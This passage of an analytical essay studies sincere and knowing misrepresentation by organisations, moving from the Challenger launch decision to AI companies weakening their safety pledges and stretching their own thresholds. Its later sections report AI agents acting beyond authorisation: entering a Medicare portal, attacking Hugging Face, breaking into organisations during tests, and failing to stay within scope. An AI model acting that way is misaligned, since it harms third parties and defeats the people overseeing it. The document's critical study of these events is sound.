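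Headquarters did know something about the problem, however. In August 1985 managers from Thiokol and Marshall gave it a briefing that listed every earlier incident. They described the lack of a good backup seal in the joints between segments as "most critical", but also concluded that it was safe to keep flying if the joints met certain conditions. The commission thought the briefing was detailed enough to require a repair before the next flight, but headquarters accepted the reassuring conclusion.

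Not everyone in the working group believed the risk was acceptable. In July 1985 the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned his vice-president in writing that a failed joint could kill people. In October his colleague Robert Ebeling opened a report on the slow progress of repairs with the word "HELP!" Ebeling came to think that Thiokol should stop shipping motors until it had fixed the seals, and he told others on the repair team. When the commission asked whether he had raised this concern, he answered, "Unfortunately, not to the right people." Vaughan acknowledges that her short summary of the case leaves out much of the disagreement.

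### The teleconference

On the afternoon of 27 January, Thiokol's engineers learned that the next morning would be far colder than at any previous launch. That evening, 34 people at three sites discussed the forecast by telephone. The engineers argued that cold rubber would be slow to seal. In an earlier bench test, a ring at 100°F had stayed in contact with the metal as the gap opened. At 75°F it had lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes. The engineers recommended against launching below 53°F.

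NASA's managers were unconvinced, partly because a flight at 75°F had also left soot behind a ring. According to testimony in another chapter of the Presidential Commission's report on the Challenger accident, George Hardy of Marshall said he was "appalled" by the recommendation, but added that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a flight and NASA might have to wait until April to meet it.

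Thiokol's people then left the line to talk among themselves. Boisjoly and another engineer kept arguing against the launch until they saw that nobody was listening. A senior vice-president, Jerry Mason, asked the head of engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. About half an hour later Thiokol came back on the line and recommended launching.

Lund later said he had not noticed at the time that the burden of proof had been reversed. Thiokol normally had to show that its motor was ready. That night, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and his engineers couldn't. Inconclusive evidence can't prove either case, so the side with the burden of proof loses.

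The evidence linking cold to O-ring damage was stronger than anyone in the discussion realised. The managers looked only at the flights on which O-rings had been damaged, and the temperatures of those flights were spread fairly evenly between 53°F and 75°F. When the commission included the flights without damage, it found that O-rings had been damaged on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the four coldest flights would all have been among the seven with damage only about once in 300 times. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the commission chose its dividing line after seeing the data and counted only the joints between segments. Nozzle joints also showed heating, soot or erosion on nine of the twenty warmer flights, which made temperature look less important.

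Nobody had suppressed the data on the undamaged flights. Vaughan reports that no one in the working group had thought of making the full comparison, and that two investigators who were not engineers made it after the accident. Unlike a company that misleads its readers by publishing only its best results, the people who selected this data misled themselves.

Most of them also seem to have been sincere about the outcome. Vaughan found that all but one of Thiokol's engineers left the teleconference expecting more damage to the seals but no catastrophe. Nobody spoke when a NASA manager asked for further comments, and people at the other sites, who could not hear the argument at Thiokol, did not know that its engineers still objected.

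The warning went no further up the chain that decided on launches. Stanley Reinartz, who managed the shuttle projects at Marshall, told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that he had decided himself not to pass it on. His deputy had advised him to alert the programme manager, Arnold Aldrich. Mulloy did speak to Aldrich later that night, but about the weather at sea, which might make NASA lose the boosters' parachutes. A written launch criterion required that call, whereas Mulloy considered the seals a matter for his own level of management. No safety representative was there to raise the question either, and the commission noted with surprise that nobody had thought to invite one.

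### A mistake or a gamble?

The commission thought it highly unlikely that the officials who approved the launch would have done so if they had known all the facts. It was more critical of the managers below them. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall centre, the commission's view was that these managers, at Marshall and at Thiokol, knew or ought to have known about the danger in the joints, but neither reduced it nor told senior officials.

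If the managers knew that Challenger's joints might well fail and launched to protect the schedule, this was the knowing version of structural hypocrisy. If they didn't know but should have, they may have been sincere, though whether they were to blame for not knowing is a separate question. Much of the public took the harsher view after the accident. *The Challenger Launch Decision* (Vaughan, 2015; enlarged edition of the 1996 book) presents the launch as a disastrous mistake rather than misconduct.

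Her main argument is that the managers broke no rules. She compared their actions with NASA's written procedures and concluded that what the commission had called violations were normal practice. But the commission cited a specific requirement to report launch constraints to the next level of management, and it found that the people at that level had never heard of the 1985 constraint. Even if the managers did follow the rules, that would not prove they were sincere, since a person can follow every rule and still know that a report is misleading.

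The evidence for sincerity differs from person to person. Aldrich and his superior did not know about the teleconference, so they could believe in good faith that the boosters were ready. Mulloy knew about both the damage and the objections. His conduct is consistent with a real belief that the seals would hold, but he also had a strong interest in believing it. Lund's case is closer to the shaded version. He first recommended against the launch, then changed his position under pressure, without any new evidence that the cold was harmless.

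In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, and its crew of seven. Insulating foam had struck the left wing at launch, and the damaged wing failed during re-entry. According to Columbia Magazine, the investigation board's findings were similar to those about Challenger. A woman at a NASA luncheon afterwards told Vaughan in tears, "I can't believe we did this again."

The two disasters happened seventeen years apart, which is good evidence that the problem did not depend on a few individuals. That is the hardest part of the three-part test to show with one accident. The similarity of the two investigations is weaker evidence than it seems, because the board had asked Vaughan to join it. The cases also drew attention only because they ended badly. Engineers working on new technology routinely accept unexpected results, often rightly, so two disasters cannot show how often the habit leads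 to harm.

### When taking a side changes the judgement

Lund's change of hats suggests another way people can be sincerely mistaken. People with a stake in the answer may weigh the same evidence differently without noticing.

In experiments for the 2010 paper *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias*, Don Moore, Lloyd Tanlu and Max Bazerman gave participants the same information about a company but assigned them to be the buyer, the seller or one side's auditor in a possible sale. Participants stated a value for the company publicly and also gave a private judgement, with an incentive to be accurate. The private judgements leaned the same way as the public ones. Participants had apparently come to believe their own valuations, because if they had only been flattering their side, they would have dropped the bias when they had an incentive to be accurate.

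Sincere people can arrive at a false picture by checking unwelcome results more than welcome ones. Suppose a company is worth $100 million, and honest estimates of its value vary randomly around that figure with a standard deviation of $10 million. An auditor on the seller's side accepts any estimate above $100 million. If her first estimate is lower, she suspects she missed something, does the work again and keeps the second answer. Her estimates will average about $104 million. An auditor on the buyer's side, who repeats only the high estimates, will average about $96 million. Both report what they calculated, and both can truthfully say they double-checked the figures that looked wrong.

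If this is how the bias arises, threats of punishment will do less than one might hope, because the auditor doesn't know there is anything to stop. It would help more if she had to decide, before she saw the first answer, how many estimates to make. But the experiment's participants had a small stake for a short time, while a real auditor has a career and a reputation to protect, which could strengthen the bias or restrain it.

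An individual's bias matters less if colleagues correct it. The economist Roland Bénabou's 2013 paper *Groupthink* models when colleagues will instead adopt the bias from one another. In his theory, expecting a bad outcome distresses people, so they are tempted to ignore bad news, but ignoring it leads them to make worse decisions.

A small example shows how denial can spread through a group. An employee hears that her project is in trouble. If she ignores the news, her own bad decisions will leave her 3 points worse off. If she faces it, she will dread the coming loss. When her colleagues face the news too, they repair most of the damage, and the dread leaves her only 2 points worse off, so she prefers to know. When they all ignore it, the project heads for a disaster she cannot prevent alone. The dread then leaves her 8 points worse off, so she is better off not thinking about it. A group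 of realists and a group in denial can therefore both be stable, even if their members have the same character and information.

In Bénabou's model, denial is contagious when it harms colleagues, because the harm makes the truth harder for them to bear. If people's excessive optimism instead makes them work harder on something still worth doing, it improves their colleagues' prospects, so the truth is easier to bear and denial limits itself. Bénabou also predicts that in hierarchies both realism and delusion will spread downwards from leaders, since a leader's mistakes affect subordinates more than theirs affect the leader. The model shows that denial can be contagious, but not that contagion explains a particular organisation's behaviour. At Thiokol, Boisjoly and Ebeling faced the bad news for months while their managers did not.

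### Staff who believed it when they arrived

An organisation can hold a false belief even if nobody in it changes their mind. *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, a 2025 post on the discussion forum LessWrong, illustrates this with an imaginary AI company. The company can either accept a 10% chance of destroying the world or lose a fifth of its market share. Financially, the end of the world is no worse for the company than bankruptcy, so it has a reason to take the gamble. Its employees would refuse if they knew the true risk. But people's estimates of the risk vary, and if the company hires only people who think the risk is low, its employees will all sincerely approve.

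Suppose people rate a danger on a scale of 0 to 100. Their ratings average 50, which is correct, with a standard deviation of 10. Only people who rate the danger below 45 are willing to work for the company. They make up about 31% of the total, and their average rating is 38.6.

The staff will also agree with one another more than outsiders do. The standard deviation of their ratings is only about 5, half the original figure. Each of them is there because of their rating, so asking more of them gives a more precise estimate of 38.6 without moving it towards 50. Someone inside could still easily take the agreement of a thousand intelligent colleagues as a reason for confidence.

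If everyone with a rating above 40 later becomes unhappy and leaves, about half of the staff will go and the average rating among the rest will fall to 34.7, even if no manager dismisses anyone. The cut-off does not have to be sharp. If each additional 10 points halved the chance that a person would join, the average rating inside the organisation would be 43.1.

The post lists other possible mechanisms, such as dividing dangerous facts among teams that rarely talk, and firing dissenters. Its author asks readers with experience of AI companies how much each one matters. A commenter who works at OpenAI offered some guesses. He called selective hiring "very real", because many people who worry about human extinction refuse to join the company, and those who care a lot often leave, largely because of stress. He doubted that keeping teams apart explained much, at least so far, because few people's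 level of concern depended on information they lacked. He also thought the company hardly ever fired people for their views on the subject.

This is one employee's impression of one company, although he was well placed to form it. He believed that the vast majority of his colleagues did not regard extinction as a serious possibility, and that most people anywhere have no strong beliefs about where their work is leading. The average rating of 38.6 in the arithmetic implies instead that the staff have thought about the danger and underestimated it. People who have never thought about it may be easier to persuade, or may not want to be asked about it.

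Selection can also work in the opposite direction. Someone who considers AI very dangerous may join the company that seems most careful, to influence what it does. Another commenter on the post pointed out that employees often justify risky work by saying that a less responsible company would gain power if theirs failed. He found it worrying that people at so many AI companies believed this about their own, since they cannot all work for the most responsible one. This kind of selection would preserve or even heighten the staff's sense of danger but distort their view of their employer.

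A difference between insiders and outsiders does not by itself show who is wrong. The example assumes that the outside average is correct. If the true danger were 38, the same hiring would produce staff who were right. This could happen if people who understand the technology are both calmer about it and more likely to work on it.

### Telling the explanations apart

Researchers could distinguish these explanations by asking the same people more than once. Suppose that outsiders rate a danger at 50, while employees who have been at a company for a year rate it at 38.6. Each explanation predicts a different history for those employees, if it is the only one at work:

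| Explanation | Before applying | After a year in the job | After reading the full internal record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection by belief | 38.6 | 38.6 | 38.6 |
| Structural secrecy | 50 | 38.6 | 50 |
| Conflict of interest | 50 | 38.6 | about 38.6 |

The first survey must take place before people apply, because someone with a job offer already has a stake in the company. The third column is based on the assumption that an impartial reader of the record would conclude that 50 is right. Real companies will show a mixture, but the size of each change would indicate how much each explanation contributes.

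Normalisation would look much like conflict of interest in this table, since both change people's views while they are in the job. An experiment could separate them. Researchers could give the O-ring record, with the names removed, to engineers unconnected with NASA. One group would see it flight by flight, with the original engineers' explanation each time, and would have to decide whether the flights should continue. The other would see all the flights at once. If the first group accepted more damage than the second, gradual presentation would be enough to cause the effect, even with no career or contract at stake.

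Changing incentives would also affect these causes differently. Paying staff for accurate forecasts might reduce a bias that comes from having a stake. It would do little about selection, because the employees already believe what they say. To change the selection, the company would have to attract people who disagree.

Evidence can settle such questions only if those proposing an explanation say in advance what would count against it. In the discussion of the LessWrong post, one participant proposed asking interviewers which traits they look for. If interviewers don't screen for beliefs, a supporter of the theory could reply that they select for "culture fit", which correlates with certain beliefs. If that failed too, the supporter could suggest an even more indirect connection. The same discussion includes a warning against defending a theory this way.

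Each retreat reduces the support a theory can gain from evidence. Suppose a theory gives an 80% chance that a survey will find a difference between applicants and other people, while the rival theory gives 20%. Finding the difference multiplies the odds of the first theory against its rival by four, and finding none divides them by four. If the theory's supporters would have accepted either result, neither can count in their favour.

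The normalisation of deviance also may not distinguish organisations whose members are sincere from those whose members know they are doing wrong. Vaughan applies it to NASA's engineers, who thought they were acting properly. She also suggests that it may have affected the executives in a price-fixing case among makers of electrical equipment. Those executives followed the customs of their industry but knew that what they did was illegal.

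A narrower version would be easier to test, for example that people do not conceal what they have come to regard as normal. The evidence on Challenger is mixed. Thiokol and Marshall wrote down the damage, the calculations and even the objections, and the commission could reconstruct the history from those documents. But the commission also concluded that as the problems with the joint became more serious, NASA played them down in briefings and reports to management.

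## Safety pledges and safety reports of AI companies

A pledge describes what an organisation will do later, whereas NASA's briefings on the O-rings described damage that had already happened. The people who write a pledge can be sincere and still leave the public with a false picture, because they or their successors may change it once it becomes hard to keep. AI companies have made many such pledges since 2023.

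Suppose a company promises to stop developing its models if they become dangerous before its safeguards are ready. The promise gains it 3 points in recruits and goodwill. It would lose 20 points by stopping while its rivals carry on, and 5 by withdrawing the promise, through bad press and disappointed staff. At first its managers see a 10% chance that they will ever have to stop. A company that intends to keep its word then expects a loss of 2 points and a gain of 3, so it can make the promise sincerely. As its models improve, that chance rises. Once it passes 25%, the company expects to lose more by keeping the promise than by withdrawing it, so the managers have a reason to change the wording before the danger arrives.

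The same managers would behave differently if the promise bound their rivals too. If each company lost only 2 points when they all stopped together, none would gain by giving up 5 to get out of the promise. Companies may also be able to avoid stopping at a smaller loss, by leaving the promise unchanged and deciding that their models are not dangerous yet. The size of that loss depends on how clear the evidence is.

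### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set out the safeguards required at each level of model capability. For example, a model that could help people make biological weapons would need stronger protection against misuse and theft. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) quotes the original policy, under which the company would "commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its models advanced faster than its safety procedures.

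Version 2.0, in October 2024, kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, but changed how Anthropic would decide whether a model needed them. Staff no longer had to rely on tests fixed in advance, but they had to argue that a model was far enough from a threshold. They could also allow six months' worth of improvements between full assessments instead of three. The policy also had an escape clause, under which Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent ones. Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

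Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the general pledge to pause. Anthropic now promises to delay a "highly capable" model in only two situations. For now, Anthropic considers a model "highly capable" if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

| Competitors that have or will soon have such a model | What Anthropic promises |
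|---|---|
| None, on clear evidence | To delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead |
| Some, and all of them can make that argument | To delay until its own safety is at least as good as theirs |
| Some, and at least one of them cannot | No promise to delay |

The last row covers the case in which a unilateral pause would have the greatest downside. It also covers cases in which Anthropic cannot tell what its competitors are doing, because both promises require strong evidence about those competitors.

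The new policy also added duties. Anthropic must publish a roadmap of safety goals and grade its own progress. Every three to six months, it must publish a Risk Report on its models, including some that only its staff use, and disclose any that pose a serious risk. The company still describes the safeguards it thinks the whole industry needs, but it no longer promises to follow them if other companies do not. The changelog in a later edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four revisions to version 3.0 by 8 July.

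### The company's reasons

Anthropic (2026) credited the old policy with some results. The policy had pushed staff to build better filters against questions about weapons, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its publication. The company had also hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but this had mostly not happened. The company's tests gave ambiguous results, American politics had turned towards competitiveness, and some of the later safeguards looked impossible for one company to achieve. A RAND report had described security against the most capable states as "currently not possible".

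The company could have kept its pledge on paper by defining the later safeguards so that they were easy to meet, but it rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. It justified the change mainly by arguing that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If a careful developer stops while careless ones go on, it said, the careless ones set the pace and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", as quoted by Futurism.

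Holden Karnofsky, who led the drafting of version 3.0, had helped METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, devise this kind of policy in 2023, and joined Anthropic full time in January 2025. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says that a voluntary pause was never a main goal. He wanted to embarrass companies into preparing safeguards early and to give legislators something to copy.

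Karnofsky thinks public commitments worked where the goal was ambitious but achievable. Making models resist attempts to trick them into helping with weapons took cooperation from many departments, which he doubts the company would have achieved without a public commitment. The later goals instead put pressure on how the company judged its own models. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability that its models would cross the next thresholds within two years, and Karnofsky saw no way to protect the models from state-backed hackers by then without pausing, perhaps for years. If staff declared a threshold crossed, the company would have to pause. He describes "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". He doesn't think the company made unreasonable calls as a result, but he felt the pressure and wanted to remove it.

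This is unusually direct testimony about an incentive to misreport, and he had no obvious reason to invent it. But it supports his case for the change, so he had a reason to emphasise it. A company can also relieve such pressure without dropping its pledge, for instance by giving the decision to outsiders who lose nothing when development stops.

The payoffs in the earlier example fit his account fairly well. The company in the example changed its pledge when it thought the pledge was likely to be tested but had not been yet, and Anthropic stressed that it was acting before its models reached the higher levels.

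### Whether it was a promise

Few critics wanted Anthropic to honour the old policy whatever the consequences. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, called the policy unworkable and thought the company was right to abandon it, but he wanted people to hold the company responsible for breaking its word. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he wrote that Anthropic employees had told him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy was binding. Some had said they were ready to pause if they could not protect their models from state-backed hackers, and none had told him that the commitment depended on rivals making the same one.

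In 2023 Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, rejected a critic's complaint that the conditions for a pause were unclear, saying they were "very clear" to anyone who had read the policy. After version 3.0 of the policy, he explained that he had meant the policy showed where the lines were, not that they would stay there. Habryka replied that a company has not committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time.

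Karnofsky answers that the policy always allowed for revision and that he had written about escape clauses from the start. He had seen few specific accounts of who promised what to whom. But he concedes that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic had made a binding commitment to pause unilaterally, and that Anthropic was responsible for this. Mowshowitz adds that the old escape clause applied when someone else had already created the danger, whereas Anthropic may now be the first to cross a threshold.

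Whether or not "promise" is the right word, this was a misrepresentation in the sense used here, because some readers of the policy believed something that turned out to be false. It is less clear who knew better at the time. The employees who reassured Habryka may have believed what they said, although he points out that some were senior enough to have drafted the policy, which makes it hard to see who could have deceived them. Karnofsky says that in 2023 he expected companies to object to any safeguard they could not achieve. If Anthropic's managers in turn relied on the experts who had proposed the policy, perhaps nobody checked whether the company could keep it.

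The impression that Anthropic would pause may have won it support. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one participant wrote that many people had relied on the pledge to pause, for instance when making career decisions. Karnofsky guessed that there was at least some truth in such claims. Any such support came before the pledge had required Anthropic to pause.

### Scores for promises and conduct

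*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on eight commitments they had made to the US government in 2023 and 2024. It broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. A company got a point for an indicator if the researchers found one of the company's own documents, published by the end of 2024, showing that it met the indicator.

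The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple scored lowest, at 13%. Apple signed in July 2024, so it had about five months to produce evidence, while the first signatories had seventeen. Companies averaged only 17% on protecting model weights, and 11 scored zero. Weights are the numbers that encode a trained model, and a thief would need them to copy it.

A score of zero means only that Wang and colleagues found no adequate evidence that a company had kept a commitment. Companies had promised to report publicly on only one of the eight subjects, and they have good reasons not to describe their defences against theft. If everything the companies published is accurate, the average score of 53% means they could have kept anywhere from about half of their commitments to all of them. A company that keeps 80% of its promises but documents only 60% of those would score 48%,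 which is less than the 50% scored by a company that keeps half of its promises and documents them all.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and companies used noncommittal phrases such as "may consider" when writing about a pause.

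So young an industry can be expected to score low against the standards of nuclear power. Stelling and colleagues therefore also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion. It would score 54%, three times the median. Taking the highest score on each criterion probably inflates that figure somewhat, because some of those scores may be high partly by luck, but luck alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

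They also warned that several companies measured risk by comparison with their competitors, which could let the industry's standards slip together. Two months after their evaluation appeared, Anthropic made such comparisons an explicit part of its policy in version 3.0. If the company relies heavily on one to justify going ahead, it must explain the comparison in its Risk Report and get its board's approval.

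The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index graded AI companies on a mix of promises and conduct. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public material and a survey. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. None of the three failing companies answered the survey, so their grades may partly reflect their lack of response. The institute has long campaigned for stronger action against catastrophic AI risk, and several of the reviewers share its concerns. Mistral objected that the method penalises companies that release their models openly and leave customers to add safety controls.

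The reviewers reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or removed earlier commitments to pause at specified danger thresholds. This is their most relevant finding, and it depends less on their opinions because anyone can check it by comparing the old and new texts. Public documents are the best evidence of a change in a pledge, but they provide only the company's own account of its conduct. None of the three studies could detect decoupling by reading documents, because a company that ignores its framework can publish the same text as one that follows it.

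### Who decides that a model is below the threshold

A safety framework has an effect only when somebody decides that a model has reached a threshold. Developers usually publish that decision in a system card or a similar report. Under Anthropic's policy, company experts assess the risks and draft a Risk Report, and other employees look for weaknesses in the draft. The company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision and then send it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company.

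The policy requires a full outside review only if a report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out information that a safety researcher would need. Anthropic decides whether the model is highly capable. The two executives, the board or the trust can each decide that the omissions matter, and regular staff can read the full report and object. These are real checks on the second question. On the first, outsiders come in only after the company has concluded that its model is very powerful. (Even then, it chooses the reviewers.)

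In the early versions of the policy, a test could come close to settling whether a model was dangerous, but this became harder as models learned more. Suppose assessors see a 20% chance that a new model could really help a novice to make a biological weapon. They give it a biology quiz that 99% of dangerous models would pass, but only 10% of harmless ones. A pass raises the chance of danger to 71%. A few years later, models know so much biology that 90% of harmless ones pass too. A pass on the same quiz then raises the chance only from 20% to 22%, so the assessors learn little from it, even if the model's answers are excellent.

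Anthropic describes a "zone of ambiguity" in which its models pass most of the tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but passing does not show that the risk is high. It wrote that "the science of model evaluation isn't well-developed enough to provide dispositive answers". The company supported a trial with real laboratory experiments, but such studies take so long that stronger models are on sale before they finish. The threshold for speeding up AI research is defined as a change in the pace of a whole field, which no short test could reproduce even in principle.

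When tests are inconclusive, staff have to use their judgement, and the consequences of the verdict can influence it. Anthropic was cautious in May 2025, when it switched on its stronger safeguards against weapons misuse because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, Karnofsky wrote, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. But those safeguards turned out to be manageable. A verdict that required a long pause would have been a far greater burden, and Karnofsky felt the pressure to find the models harmless when preparing for the risk level that would require one.

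### Thresholds that did not bind

In its safety report on GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026, OpenAI classified the model as highly capable in cybersecurity, the first of its models to get that rating. Gallagher argues in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that, under OpenAI's framework, this should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, which means a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend. The article was written for the Midas Project, a group that tracks and criticises changes in AI companies' policies.

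In the introduction to the report, OpenAI wrote that it was "activating associated safeguards". On page 29 it acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard, but defended them by calling the framework's wording ambiguous. It read the framework as requiring the safeguards only if the model could also work by itself over long periods, which the company said it had no robust way to measure. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, another critic, thought the wording was clear.

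Under OpenAI's interpretation, the requirement could not take effect until somebody invented a better test. The company published the admission, and a careful reader of page 29 could learn that its compliance was in dispute. Anyone who read only the introduction would have thought the safeguards were in place, much as anyone who read only the opening of OpenAI's Astra announcement missed the weaker scores in its tables.

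Gallagher's other examples vary in strength. xAI pledged in August 2025 not to deploy any model that lied in more than half of the cases on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, explaining that the limit did not apply to models made for coding. A later model scored 49%. Google promised in its framework to run new evaluations after a material increase in performance. When it released a much improved version of its "Deep Think" mode in February 2026, a spokesperson first said that the evaluation of an older model covered it, and then that the company had done further tests. A week later Google published a report on a new model, which suggests to Gallagher that Deep Think had been running on that model. This is an inference, whereas two published numbers show that xAI breached its own limit.

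Legislators have begun to attach penalties to such promises, which gives companies a reason to write rules that are easy to keep. A California law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and sets fines of up to $1 million for violating it. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate document to comply with it. According to Gallagher, this document is much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy and contains no binding safeguards. The detailed promises stayed in the voluntary policy, which Anthropic could revise two months later without facing a fine.

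### When the public finds out

A company can also mislead people by disclosing accurate information late. OpenAI learned in August 2026 that one of its agents had entered a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June. It told the Australian government on 10 September, between 10 and 40 days after finding out and more than two months after the event.

Some delay is reasonable, because a company has to establish that an intrusion took place, which agent was responsible and what it reached, and a mistaken report to a foreign government would cause trouble. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, during this delay, so customers who judged the company's control over its agents that week did not know about the Medicare intrusion. The dates alone do not show that the launch influenced the timing of the report, or even that the same people knew about both the launch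 and the intrusion.

Researchers could test whether a company delays bad news by comparing how long it takes to publish favourable and unfavourable results. They would need the date on which staff first learned of each result, which no company publishes systematically, and the date on which the company published it. If favourable results took three days on average and unfavourable ones thirty, the public would always have too rosy a picture, even if the company eventually published everything. Bad news usually needs more checking, so a fair comparison would use results of similar complexity.

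Deadlines in companies' own policies may not help much. Anthropic promises to discuss certain powerful internal models publicly within 30 days of determining that they fall under its reporting rules, so the deadline depends on when the company makes that determination. If an employee reports a breach of the policy that proves real and involves a material safety risk, the company must promptly tell its board, but it "may" tell the public.

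### Bad news that companies volunteered

AI companies also made many disclosures in 2026 that reflected badly on them. In August, OpenAI published a technical report on its agents' July attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. In September, it shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests, Anadolu Agency reported.

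OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face attack is weaker evidence of candour than it seems. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, and by then silence would have been risky. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence, at least about conduct, because OpenAI gave up revenue from a finished model in response to its own test results, as a safety framework is meant to make it do.

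Anthropic's disclosure shows that a company can report an event accurately and still interpret it in its own favour. In a letter to Congress, Anthropic wrote that the break-ins were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". It later backed away from this interpretation, according to a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, that Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered Calvin with a list of costly decisions, including delaying its Mythos model, filtering biological questions aggressively and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agrees that these decisions cost the company a good deal, though he thinks other considerations forced several of them.

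The most striking counterexample came after the pledge to pause had been dropped. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic was holding back its next generation of models. He wrote that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back". According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, the company postponed the start of pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model, from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It also moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work and said that no incident had prompted the delay.

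News organisations described the step differently. In *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Eadicicco reported a pause in the general release of new advanced models. The difference matters because delaying pre-training postpones the next model itself, while a company that only holds back a release can keep building more powerful models in private.

Amodei called six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. If the nearest rival is three months behind, six weeks is half the lead. So a company can slow down alone, without a pledge that forces it to, contrary to what the example at the start of this section suggests. But the manager in that example faced an open-ended stop, while Anthropic chose a delay whose length it controlled. Investors also did not seem to find the delay expensive. HuffPost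 Greece's *Anthropic*, citing the Financial Times, reported that the newly public company's shares rose 8%. One day's trading in a new stock can have many causes, but a rise is hard to reconcile with the view that any pause is commercially ruinous.

In April, Mowshowitz had promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at a significant cost. He did not say how long the pause had to be, so whether six weeks counts is a matter of opinion.

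### Direction, new staff and incentives

The wording of the pledges meets the first condition of the three-part test fairly well. Four competing companies weakened their commitments to pause, and the reviewers named no company that had strengthened its commitment. Anthropic also made changes in the other direction, adding Risk Reports and promising some outside review. But a reader who had relied on the old pledges would have expected more restraint than the companies now promise.

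There is much less evidence about how companies judge whether a model has reached a threshold. Showing that they tend to understate danger would require knowing how dangerous the models really were, which even the developers don't know. Anthropic may even have been too cautious when it activated stronger safeguards in 2025. Karnofsky's testimony shows the direction of the pressure on these judgements, but he denies that it changed them.

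Four companies with different staff made the same retreat, which suggests that new people would make it too. Karnofsky, who led the change at Anthropic, had not been at the company when it made the original pledge. But he was hardly a random replacement, since he had helped invent this kind of policy and had never thought it a good idea for one company to pause alone. The companies also copy one another and hire from the same small pool, so their four similar decisions are weaker evidence than four independent ones would be.

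Version 3.0 changes Anthropic's incentives, because a finding of danger no longer obliges the company to stop in most circumstances. Karnofsky expects this to make it easier to be honest in Risk Reports. If he is right, Anthropic should now be more willing to say that a model has crossed a threshold. Counting such findings before and after February 2026 would not settle whether he is right, because the models have also become more capable.

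The new system also gives Anthropic an incentive to choose goals it can meet. On 19 October 2026, its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reported that the company had met a safeguard-testing goal nearly three months early. The goal was for its automated system to find at least as many serious ways round its filters for weapons questions as the outside hackers it pays for reports. This goal was specific, and the company had expressed only moderate confidence that it would succeed. But Anthropic chose the goal, designed the comparison and graded the result, and it had decided that its goals should be achievable. A long list of completed goals could therefore reassure readers without showing that the safeguards are strong enough for the models they protect.

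To test Karnofsky's claim more directly, researchers could give two groups of experienced assessors the same file of ambiguous test results. They would tell one group that a finding of danger would stop development for a year, and the other that it would lead only to a published warning. If the first group found danger less often, the consequences of the finding would be affecting their judgement. Ideally the assessors would be company employees, because outsiders with no shares and no colleagues waiting for the launch would feel less of the pressure he described.

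## Auditors paid by those they audit

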